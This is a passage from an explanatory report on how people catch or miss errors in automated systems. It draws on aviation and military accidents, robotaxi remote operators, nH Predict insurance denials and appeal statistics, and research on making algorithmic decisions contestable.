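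The controller's instruction might have worked if the DHL plane had stayed level, and TCAS would probably have separated the planes if both crews had obeyed it. Mixing the two methods was worse than using either, because the crews moved in the same direction without knowing it. In response to the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made clear in 2003 that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. This restriction on human override made sense because TCAS coordinates both planes, while a crew can see only part of the situation.

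### Pilots fighting software they had not heard of

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both planes had software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when it calculated that the nose was too high and the plane might stall. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air plane, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS did not compare its reading with that of a second sensor on the other side of the plane.

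Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that the Lion Air crew counteracted the MCAS software more than 20 times before losing control, within twelve minutes of take-off. The software repeated its error each time the pilots corrected it. They had not learned about MCAS in training, and their manual did not describe it. Their experience with older 737s could also have misled them, because on those aircraft pulling back the control column stopped the automatic trim from pushing the nose down. On the newer aircraft, Boeing had disabled this function whenever MCAS was active.

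The pilots could have switched off the motor that moved the tail. The previous evening, the same plane had developed the same fault on a flight from Bali to Jakarta. That crew, who had an additional pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor and landed safely. But they did not mention the switches or the stall warning in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn how they had handled the fault.

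The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's investigators, the pilots called for the cut-out switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first pushed the nose down. This stopped MCAS, but it also cut power to the electric motor they needed to bring the nose back up. They could not turn the backup wheel by hand, probably because the plane was flying so fast that the air pressed too hard on the tail. About two and a half minutes later, they apparently restored the power. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed within half a minute.

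American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report said too little about how the crew handled the plane, including its speed. The criticism is fair, since a slower plane would have been easier to control by hand. But the pilots were dealing with false stall warnings and unreliable speed readings at the same time, and Boeing's emergency procedure assumed that they would manage.

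Boeing's assumption about reaction time was also doubtful. A US House committee wrote in its 2020 report that Boeing had expected pilots to respond to an MCAS fault within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

The committee also described a risk estimate that did not lead to an override. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration calculated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency could have grounded the planes, but it let them fly while Boeing worked on new software, a decision no pilot could change.

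### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery sent the plane an electronic request to identify itself and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

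The estimate was wrong because the criteria for such a missile were so broad that they matched the path of a descending plane. The soldiers also lacked the means to check it. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited its contact with headquarters and its access to the wider picture of air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. The inquiry thought that the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed if the soldiers had waited, but waiting would have seemed dangerous because they believed a missile was about to hit them.

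In a 2005 review of the Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated that there had been about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, software that detected every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would raise four false alarms for each real one, so an operator who fired at every alarm would be wrong 80% of the time. The board noted that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach might suit a mass missile attack, but many friendly planes were flying over Iraq.

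### Stanislav Petrov

The best-known correct override is poorly documented. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles came. The usual explanation is that the system misclassified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

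In later interviews, Petrov gave good reasons for his decision. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He therefore had evidence that was not included in the satellite estimate. However, he also said he had felt the odds were about even and had relied partly on instinct.

Most of this account comes from Petrov, speaking in the 1990s or later. His former commander confirmed the false alarm after the Soviet Union collapsed, but the authorities have published no full investigation or recording of the events. The log has no entries for the crucial minutes. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for the gap, and that he hadn't written anything because he was holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

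It is also unclear what Petrov prevented. He could not launch missiles, and Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that a nuclear response would have required confirmation from several systems. His superiors might also have rejected the warning. The case is therefore weak evidence that his override prevented a nuclear war, though it is good evidence that a person can correctly dismiss a machine's urgent warning.

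### What failed in each case

| Case | What failed | Time for a person to act |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Austin | The remote assistant's answer; perhaps the question or the assistant's information | Not published |
| Tesla, remote driving | The remote driving; perhaps the operators' information | Not published |
| Uber, Tempe | The estimate and the time allowed | 0.2 seconds after the alarm |
| Überlingen | The controller's information and the rules on authority | 36 seconds after TCAS's instruction |
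| Lion Air 610 | The estimate and the pilots' information | Several minutes |
| Ethiopian 302 | The estimate and the pilots' means of acting | Under four minutes |
| Patriot | The estimate, the soldiers' information and the time allowed | About one minute |
| Petrov | The estimate, which he rejected | Several minutes, by his account |

Having more time did not reliably lead to a better decision. The Lion Air pilots had thousands of times longer than the Uber operator did after her alarm, but they did not know what was causing the problem. An extra minute would have helped the Patriot soldiers because the Tornado's changing path would have given them new evidence, but it would have helped a remote assistant looking at an unclear picture only if the assistant could ask for a better one.

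Where a person has too little time to react, engineers can slow the vehicle sooner, warn the operator at the first sign of doubt or let the machine brake on its own. Uber's engineers instead made the software wait for an operator it had not yet alerted. Rules for settling conflicts over authority need to be set before an emergency, since the crews over Überlingen could hardly have negotiated one in 36 seconds.

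The sorting also depends on how far back investigators look. In Tempe, they could have stopped at the operator's phone, or gone on to the delay, the missing second operator and the managers who approved both. The NTSB examined the company's decisions, but naming the operator's inattention as the probable cause still shaped how people assigned blame. Because investigators know the outcome, a warning may look obvious in their report even if it was one of many that day, most of them false.

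### Overrides that nobody counts

Investigators usually begin with an accident, so they rarely learn of an override that prevented one. The crew that saved the Lion Air plane the evening before it crashed would probably have remained unknown if the next flight had landed safely.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, writes that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but the data come from reports that companies file only after crashes. Five crashes would mean that one takeover in ten went wrong if Tesla's operators had taken over 50 times, but one in 2,000 if they had taken over 10,000 times. Tesla has not published the number of takeovers. Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often remote staff intervene, and all of them refused to tell him, according to School Bus Fleet's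 *Senate Report*.

Aviation partly fills this gap with confidential reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their mistakes and near misses to a programme run by NASA, usually with some protection from penalties. These reports can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone, but they can't reliably show how often such events happen, because people choose what to report.

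Austin's record is more complete because its buses have cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arms, whether or not anyone is hurt. Koopman points out that this is the main reason so many of the known incidents come from Austin, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on someone noticing the car. A city may therefore have no reported incidents because its buses have no cameras.

Even the cameras record only the failures. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in a statement to CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's rough calculation suggests that they break the law there perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter. To judge the remote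 assistants, investigators would also need a log of every question the cars sent, the answer, and what the bus was doing, including the cases where the assistant was right and the car stayed where it was.

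## What appeal records show

When an insurer refuses to pay for care, the patient can appeal, and the insurer records the result whether or not anyone was harmed. Appeal records therefore include many mistakes that would never lead to an accident report. Some of the most complete records concern nursing-home care in the United States, where insurers have used a program called nH Predict.

### A forecast of 16.6 days

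Medicare is US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. About half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide taxpayer-funded coverage. Traditional Medicare typically pays for up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Medicare Advantage insurers must follow Medicare's coverage rules, but they judge whether each patient still meets them, and shorter stays save them money.

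Many of them hired naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict. The insurer UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023) describe how the program works in *Finalist*, a collection of their reports for STAT. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The program finds similar people in a database of six million past patients, estimates how long this patient will stay, and gives a target discharge date.

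A forecast like this can predict a group's average stay exactly and still be too short for many of its members. Suppose five similar patients stayed for 8, 10, 12, 18 and 35 days. Their average stay is 16.6 days, but two of the five stayed longer, one of them for more than twice the average. If an insurer stops paying at the average, the patients who recover slowly lose their cover while they still need care.

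Length of stay is also a proxy for recovery. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. The database may therefore record the day a patient's money ran out as the day she recovered. NaviHealth had published no study of the forecasts' accuracy.

In 2019, nH Predict forecast that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day and concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. Medical notes from that month recorded her pain at the top of the scale. She could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days when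 asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria.

While Walter fought the decision, she spent her life savings and had to enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. If she needed all of that care, the stay she needed was more than twice as long as the forecast. The judge could see this from evidence that was already in the notes when the insurer stopped paying.

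### Targets for staff, and UnitedHealth's answer

NaviHealth's case managers could recommend a longer stay, but one of the company's doctors made the final decision. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, in 2022 the company wanted case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast days. It narrowed the target to less than 1% for 2023.

The company calculated the target across all of a case manager's patients. If nH Predict predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total 101 days. If one patient needed ten extra days, the other nine had to leave a total of nine days early for the case manager to meet the target. Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing it. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

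UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors make the decisions to deny coverage based on Medicare's criteria, not on a tool or a single performance goal. NaviHealth added that the target was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care.

A doctor can make every decision and still follow the forecast nearly every time. Case managers assembled the records and chose whether to press for more care, so a target set for them could affect what reached the doctor. When staff complained that one doctor kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager said that the company had not known of such complaints and that it trained its doctors to read every document. To find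 out whether the forecast influenced the doctors' decisions, researchers would have to compare decisions made with and without it, as some of the experiments on clinicians did.

The target could also make the forecasts look better than they were. If staff work to end each stay near the predicted date, an audit comparing predicted and actual stays will show close agreement, even if patients are leaving too soon.

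### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) describes how 91-year-old Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. He could not start physical therapy until the bones began to heal. UnitedHealth stopped paying around 20 July, after two and a half weeks of therapy, although his therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced movement. It rejected his appeal on the grounds that he could feed himself and needed little help with hygiene and grooming.

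Judge Tunheim has since found that Medicare law overrode several of the state-law claims, according to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In the surviving claims, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own Evidence of Coverage, the document that tells members what their plan covers. They say they paid for a promised review of their insurance claims and got nH Predict instead. A court could decide the surviving claims without determining how accurate nH Predict's forecasts were.

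The documents UnitedHealth has been ordered to produce might reveal more. A magistrate judge ruled on the plaintiffs' requests on 9 March 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that she granted six of the seven categories at least in part. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (InsuranceNewsNet) reports that she extended the original 30 March deadline to 29 April after UnitedHealth said it needed longer because some records went back nearly nine years. In May she allowed a further extension in an *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

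In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over a price a company has filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the plaintiffs measure part of their loss by the premiums they say they overpaid. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had known of this defence since 2023, and that they would now need evidence of what the company had disclosed to regulators. The court allowed the defence on 1 September, and its *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

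UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later. It admitted that it had not covered Lokken's care after the denial, and denied most of the other allegations. The court had not yet certified a class, so the case covered only the named patients. Nobody had proved that nH Predict caused a wrongful denial.

The best-known number from the case is also unproven. The *Class Action Complaint* alleges that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has a "90% error rate". It bases this on the claim, made "upon information and belief", that insurers or judges reverse over 90% of appealed denials. The figure is therefore an alleged overturn rate, and nobody had compared the forecasts with how long patients needed care.

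The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial, but that figure comes from a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. If both this figure and the reversal rate were right, two patients would appeal out of every 1,000 denials, about two would win, and the other 998 denials would remain untested. With so few denials appealed, the reversal rate is almost useless as an estimate of the program's errors.

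### The Inspector General's figures

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published better data in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The report covers requests in June 2024 to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. The 19 insurers it reviewed had 29.3 million members, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollment, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care.

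The insurers denied 12% of the requests, with individual rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their doctors or hospitals appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. NaviHealth processed half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own denials on appeal.

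These figures cover requests for admission to a nursing facility. Walter and Lokken were already in one when their insurers stopped paying, so the review does not measure the kind of denial they received. It also does not show that an algorithm made any of the denials. NaviHealth ran nH Predict while patients were still in hospital, as Ross and Herman reported, and the result may have influenced some admission decisions. But the insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else, and a simple rule about residents could produce that gap without any forecast.

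The percentages do allow a calculation of how many denials could have been wrong. Out of 1,000 denials:

| Result | Denials |
|---|---|
| Reversed on appeal | 171 |
| Upheld on appeal | 9 |
| Never appealed | 820 |

Suppose for now that every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right. The share of denials that were wrong could then be anywhere from 17%, if all 820 unchallenged denials were right, to 99%, if all 820 were wrong. The appeals cannot narrow this range because they contain no information about the 82% of denials that nobody challenged.

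Any figure in between depends on an assumption about the untested denials. If a tenth of those were wrong, about 25% of all denials would be wrong, and if half were, 58% would be. The overall share would reach the 90% in the lawsuit only if 89% of the untested denials were wrong. Wrongful denials made up between 2% and 12% of all requests, including the 88% that insurers approved.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

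People who appeal differ from people who don't. If patients with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal, mistakes are less common among the denials that nobody appeals. But an appeal takes energy and often help. Holly Hennessy told Ross and Herman that she made about 100 phone calls after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for the care of her mother, Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg. A patient just as ill as Millam, with no daughter to make those calls, might never appeal. HHS OIG said the high overturn rate raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed, but it could not count the mistakes among them.

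The reviewer may also see new evidence. Insurers often explain reversals by saying that the hospital sent missing records with the appeal. If the first request left out a therapist's notes, both the refusal and the later approval could have been right given the records available at the time. The patient's condition can also change between the two reviews. Some of the 171 reversals may therefore not have corrected errors of judgement, which would put the true minimum below 17%.

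Missing records are a weaker excuse for a reversal rate of 95%, because an insurer that keeps approving the same requests once the records arrive could ask for them before it refuses. HHS OIG recommended that the agency running Medicare address any problems in the first reviews that were causing the reversals. The agency did not explicitly accept or reject the recommendation.

Another possible explanation is that insurers reverse denials for almost anyone who appeals. They decided these appeals themselves, and reversing every one would cost an insurer little while 82% of its denials stood. The Lokken plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth counts on most patients not appealing. The figures are consistent with that allegation, but also with conscientious second reviewers correcting the mistakes of careless first reviewers.

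An upheld denial can be wrong too. NH Predict had forecast a 15-day stay for Millam, whose doctor had ordered her to keep weight off her leg for at least six weeks. She lost her first two appeals, one to the insurer and one to an outside reviewer, before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full. A record that ended after the second appeal would have made her denial look correct. But the KFF Health News article *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a patient named Sullivan who lost twice and then lost again before a judge, even though UnitedHealthcare sent nobody to the hearing.

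A low overturn rate does not prove that decisions are good either. The American Hospital Association reports from a companion review that insurers reversed only 43% of appealed denials for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals. But naviHealth had denied 68% and 73% of requests for these hospitals, respectively. Suppose one insurer denies 10 of 100 requests and another denies 60 of 100, and every denied patient appeals. If the first reverses nine denials and the second reverses 24, the second has a lower overturn rate (40% against 90%) even though it wrongly refused more people.

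Nobody appeals an approval, so these records also omit patients whose stays were approved but who would have been better off at home. Nursing homes have at times kept people longer than necessary to earn more, and a longer stay brings a risk of infection. An auditor would need a random sample of all nH Predict's forecasts, and an independent judgement of how much care each patient needed, to calculate its error rate.

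### Appeals for a liver transplant

Since 2011, the National Appeals Panel has heard appeals from UK doctors whose patients do not meet the standard criteria for joining the liver transplant waiting list. Some of these criteria are calculated scores. The panel approved one patient with cystic fibrosis whose liver disease score was below the usual minimum of 49, because swollen veins showed that the disease was more serious than the score indicated. The panel does not review the Transplant Benefit Score, which ranks many of the patients already on the list.

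Each of the UK's seven liver transplant centres has one vote, but the centre that submits an appeal can't vote on it. Approval normally takes four votes. The panel looks for a chance above 50% of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life, and a risk above 9% of dying from liver disease within a year without a transplant. A poor quality of life that a transplant should improve can also count.

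Doctors submitted 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020, and the panel approved 128 of them, or 86%.

| Patients | Appeals | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, super-urgent | 56 | 52 (93%) |
| Adults, elective | 83 | 66 (80%) |
| Children | 10 | 10 (100%) |

It declined 19 adults, 12 of whom had cancer, and doctors withdrew the other two appeals.

Of the 118 adults the panel approved, 95 received a transplant. Among those, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five. The national figures for adults having a planned first transplant under the standard criteria are about 95% and 83%. The appeal patients were fairly young, with a median age of 39, and nobody matched them with similar patients on the ordinary list. The comparison therefore can't show that they were better candidates, but it does suggest that the panel was not wasting livers. Nine of the ten children also received transplants,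 and six of them were alive at the last follow-up.

The panel's 86% and the insurers' 95% measure different things. The panel grants exceptions to a general rule, and the rule can be sound even if most of the exceptions are justified. Specialists choose which cases to submit and the chair screens them, so weak appeals seldom reach a vote. The American insurers reversed decisions about individual patients, whose circumstances the first reviewer should have considered.

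The UK records are useful because they include what happened to patients after the decision. If most of those approved had died within a year, the panel would have had reason to change its standards. The records of refusals are less useful. None of the 19 declined adults received a transplant after the appeal, so we can't tell how they would have done with one, a problem known as selective labels. Nobody knows how many other patients might have qualified if their doctors had appealed.

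### What delay does to a medical appeal

Appeal records count a reversal the same way whether or not it can make up for the harm to the patient. A patient who loses coverage can stay and risk the bill, or leave. Millam stayed, and went home in late October 2020, after nearly three months, with a bill of almost $40,000. The judge ruled in her favour on 25 November, and money could make up for most of the harm. If she had gone home in August, unable to put weight on her leg, a ruling in November could not have given her the weeks of care she had missed.

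Some patients die before they can win an appeal. Chris Comfort, who helps run a palliative hospital in New York, told Ross and Herman that people with about three months to live can face an appeals process lasting up to two and a half years. In the Lokken case, estates now represent at least five of the eight patients. Those five can no longer benefit from the care in dispute, though this doesn't show that the denials hastened anyone's death.

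The liver panel works much faster. Centres have 12 hours to respond to a super-urgent appeal, and elective cases normally take up to five working days. But quick approval does not guarantee a transplant. Of the 23 approved adults who never received one, ten came off the list because their condition had worsened, and two more died waiting. The survival figures of 98% and 90% exclude these patients.

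Winning an appeal may also bring only a short reprieve if the insurer can issue another denial. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor, was recovering from brain surgery in 2022 when naviHealth began to deny payment for his nursing care. His wife Gloria won two appeals. A third denial came a few days after the second win, and she lost that appeal. He went home with a fever and pain in his head and neck, and by the next morning he did not know who he was. He spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis.

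A patient with an 80% chance of winning any one appeal has only a 51% chance of winning three in a row, if the results are independent. The Bents won two of their three appeals, which would appear in the records as a 67% overturn rate, but Mr. Bent was sent home because of the one they lost.

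## What a person needs to challenge a risk score

A patient who appeals has to give the reviewer a reason to change the decision, and an explanation of the score may not contain one. Ruth, a hypothetical 82-year-old patient, is in a nursing home with a broken hip. Her insurer's software predicts that she will recover in 16 days, with a 30% chance that she will still need nursing care on day 17. The insurer keeps paying only if that chance is above 50%, so it tells her that her cover will end.

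Ruth may want to know why the insurer refused, what would change its decision next time, or how to show that it was wrong. She might learn from an explanation that the software relied on her age, her fracture and how far she can walk. The explanation can accurately describe what the software used even if one of those facts is wrong or the software left out something important. Advice on what to change is even less useful to her. The insurer might have kept paying if she had needed help with eating, but she can't reasonably act on that.

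Huang and Grote point out that advice and evidence of error usually involve different facts. Useful advice is about things a person can change, such as her work experience, while evidence of discrimination is often about things she can't, such as her race.

### What counts as a wrong decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* defines two ways a decision can be wrong. A decision is *normatively contestable* if it does not match the fact the organisation wanted to know, which here is whether Ruth will still need care on day 17. It is *epistemically contestable* if it does not match what her characteristics justify. The insurer should pay if the true probability that someone with her characteristics will need care is above its 50% threshold. But the software only estimates this probability from the characteristics on record, and both the estimate and the record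 can be wrong.

If the 30% figure is accurate for people with Ruth's characteristics, refusing her is epistemically correct, but it is still normatively wrong if she is one of the 30% who need care.

Both definitions hold the insurer to its own aims. The paper argues that most disputes never reach a court, and that an organisation committed to its principles should reverse a decision that violates them. This approach works less well if the insurer would rather save money than follow its principles, and the paper leaves such adversarial disputes to future research.

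The paper also proves that three common kinds of explanation cannot establish either kind of error. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. LIME estimates how each input affects the result for similar cases, and Anchors finds conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same. In the paper's example, a model rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 38 more. If two applications this similar deserve the same answer, one of the answers must be wrong, but the mistake could be approving the larger loan. The model was deliberately crude and slightly less accurate than approving everyone, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

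### Evidence that could reverse a decision

According to the paper, three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal: incorrect inputs, relevant facts that the model did not use, and disagreement between equally good models.

*Incorrect inputs.* Ruth's record says that she lives with her husband, who died in the spring. With the correct entry, the software calculates a 58% chance that she will need care, which is above the threshold. The insurer can't easily dismiss this result, because it would have to question the model it used to refuse her. To make this challenge, Ruth needs to see her record and try other values in the software.

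*Ignored facts.* Ruth's surgeon has told her to put no weight on her leg for six weeks, but the software has no field for this. The paper proves that using additional evidence cannot increase the average number of wrong decisions if the predictions are the best possible both with and without it. However, this is guaranteed only for a threshold of 50%, like the insurer's. At other thresholds, new evidence can improve decisions while making mistakes more common. In the invented hospital records, where the threshold was 5%, discharging all 700 low-risk patients was a mistake in 21 cases. Keeping in the 100 who were confused would cause 85 needless stays and still miss six patients who came to harm, making 91 mistakes. But a 5% threshold treats a missed harm as 19 times as bad as a needless stay, so the total loss would fall from the equivalent of 399 needless stays to 199.

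The insurer has no model that includes the surgeon's order, so Ruth has to argue how much the order should change her estimate. She has an advantage over a loan applicant because a nurse can examine her on day 17 and see whether she needs care, whereas nobody can check today whether a loan will be repaid.

*Disagreement between models.* Developers make some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the insurer trains 20 such models, and Ruth would lose her cover under 14 of them and keep it under six. Whichever answer is correct, at least six models are wrong, so a model chosen at random from the 20 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

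The disagreement shows that her refusal depended partly on which model the insurer happened to use. That is a good reason to review her case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than the paper suggests. It doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that the refusal was wrong, because if refusing was correct, the insurer used one of the 14 models that got it right. Even if all 20 models agreed, the refusal could still be wrong, because they could all have been trained on the same patients who went home when their money ran out.

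### Starting a review

Under Huang and Grote's lower standard, a person who shows a serious possibility of error is entitled to a review but not to a reversal. The law or practice in each field determines how much evidence that takes. The disagreement among the 20 models should get Ruth a review, and the surgeon's order might then get her a reversal. The applicant who should have asked for a larger loan might also get a review, although her evidence is weaker because most models make some odd decisions.

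Even with this lower standard, Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations are unlikely to be enough on their own. Any one decision has many true counterfactual explanations, and an organisation can choose to disclose the harmless ones. A rejected job applicant might learn that neither being white nor being a man would have helped her, without learning that being both would have. To rule out discrimination, she would need to test every combination of characteristics, and there are 31 combinations for five yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

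Counterfactual explanations are also an inefficient way to find a clerical error. If a bank has recorded someone's debts wrongly, it can show her the record so that she can spot the mistake.

Using an explanation as evidence can require expert knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a model rates as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would rate his risk lower if he ate meat, presumably because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so he argues that the pattern does not apply to him. However, thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, which weakens the example. The prediction could still be right even if the reason for it does not apply to Yaojun.

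Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the field.

### Rerunning the decision with different inputs

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes giving a person 30 days after an adverse decision to request access to a test version of the system. She could change the inputs up to 50 times and see the resulting scores, but not the model's internal workings. The organisation would have to use the version that made the original decision. If it had not kept that version, a reviewer would presume in her favour.

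A person would have grounds for an appeal if, for example, changing a detail that should be irrelevant moved her across the decision threshold or shifted her rank by more than 15 percentile points. The organisation would then have to justify the difference.

In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, which suggests that the software penalises age. Replacing the older programming tools on her CV with newer ones raises it to 0.69. That result is harder to interpret, because an employer may have a good reason to want experience with the newer tools. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should not affect the score and leaves those disputes to an adjudicator.

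Rerunning the decision would help Ruth show that the entry about her husband matters, but it would not help with the surgeon's order, because she can't change an input that the software doesn't have.

Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal disputes about algorithms. In the resolved cases, challengers who had some access to evidence about the system succeeded 93% of the time, while those without access succeeded in one case out of 11. In four cases the organisation gave a detailed explanation but no access, and all four challenges failed. Stewart acknowledges that access may not have caused the successes, because lawyers may avoid cases they can't prove and strong cases may be more likely to gain access. The percentages are also rough, because one person classified all the cases and Stewart counts three failed challenges in the text as having had access, although the paper's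 list shows no access for any of them.

### Gaming, privacy, trade secrets and cost

People could use the tests to learn how to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 queries would cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a typical system. Stewart adds that testers have used paired applications to detect housing discrimination in the United States since 1968 without causing widespread cheating. For fraud detection, only licensed representatives would have access.

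The limit of 50 queries protects better against copying a whole model than against finding one useful answer. Someone who halves the range each time can find a cut-off among about 1,000 values in only ten queries. Ruth can't easily falsify her therapist's notes, but a nursing home that charges by the day could learn what to write in them. Organisations could also cheat by making the software behave better during tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits and penalties to prevent this.

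Stewart says little about privacy beyond excluding other people's data from the results. Huang and Grote warn that repeated queries could let someone infer sensitive information or reconstruct the model. The methods that protect against this require limiting queries, which also gives people like Ruth fewer chances to find an error.

Stewart argues that companies can keep their trade secrets because the tests reveal only scores. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* accepts that test access might expose proprietary information, but argues that the right to contest could become meaningless without this kind of evidence.

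Stewart estimates the cost of the testing infrastructure from American credit-report disputes, which number about 8 million a year among 200 million consumers and cost $5 to $10 each. On that basis, the infrastructure would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a system. The estimate does not appear to include the cost of professional helpers, whom many people would probably need. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* questions whether an organisation that can't support challenges should automate the decision at all.

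### The Idaho Medicaid formula

Landau and colleagues' 2024 workshop on government systems considered an Idaho case in which rerunning the formula would probably have missed the error. The state used the formula to set Medicaid care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets fell sharply, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula on the grounds that it was a trade secret.

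A lawsuit forced the state to disclose the formula. The challengers then learned that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and implausible entries, and had built the formula from the rest. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated the participants' right to due process.

Rerunning the formula would have shown participants how different answers changed their budgets, but not how the state had treated its records. To learn that, experts had to examine the data behind the formula. The lawsuit also addressed a fault that affected everyone, whereas a successful individual appeal might have corrected only one budget.

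### Designing systems that people can contest

In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues organised ideas from earlier research into five system features and six developer practices. The features are safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. One possible safeguard is a second automated system, run by another organisation, that checks each decision and sends disagreements to a human. The practices include debating modelling choices during development, monitoring quality after deployment and allowing third-party oversight.

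This framework sets out what designers should consider but doesn't measure how well they have done it. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score from 0 to 1, calculated from eight weighted properties, including explainability (0.30), openness to contestation (0.12) and ease of contestation (0.07).

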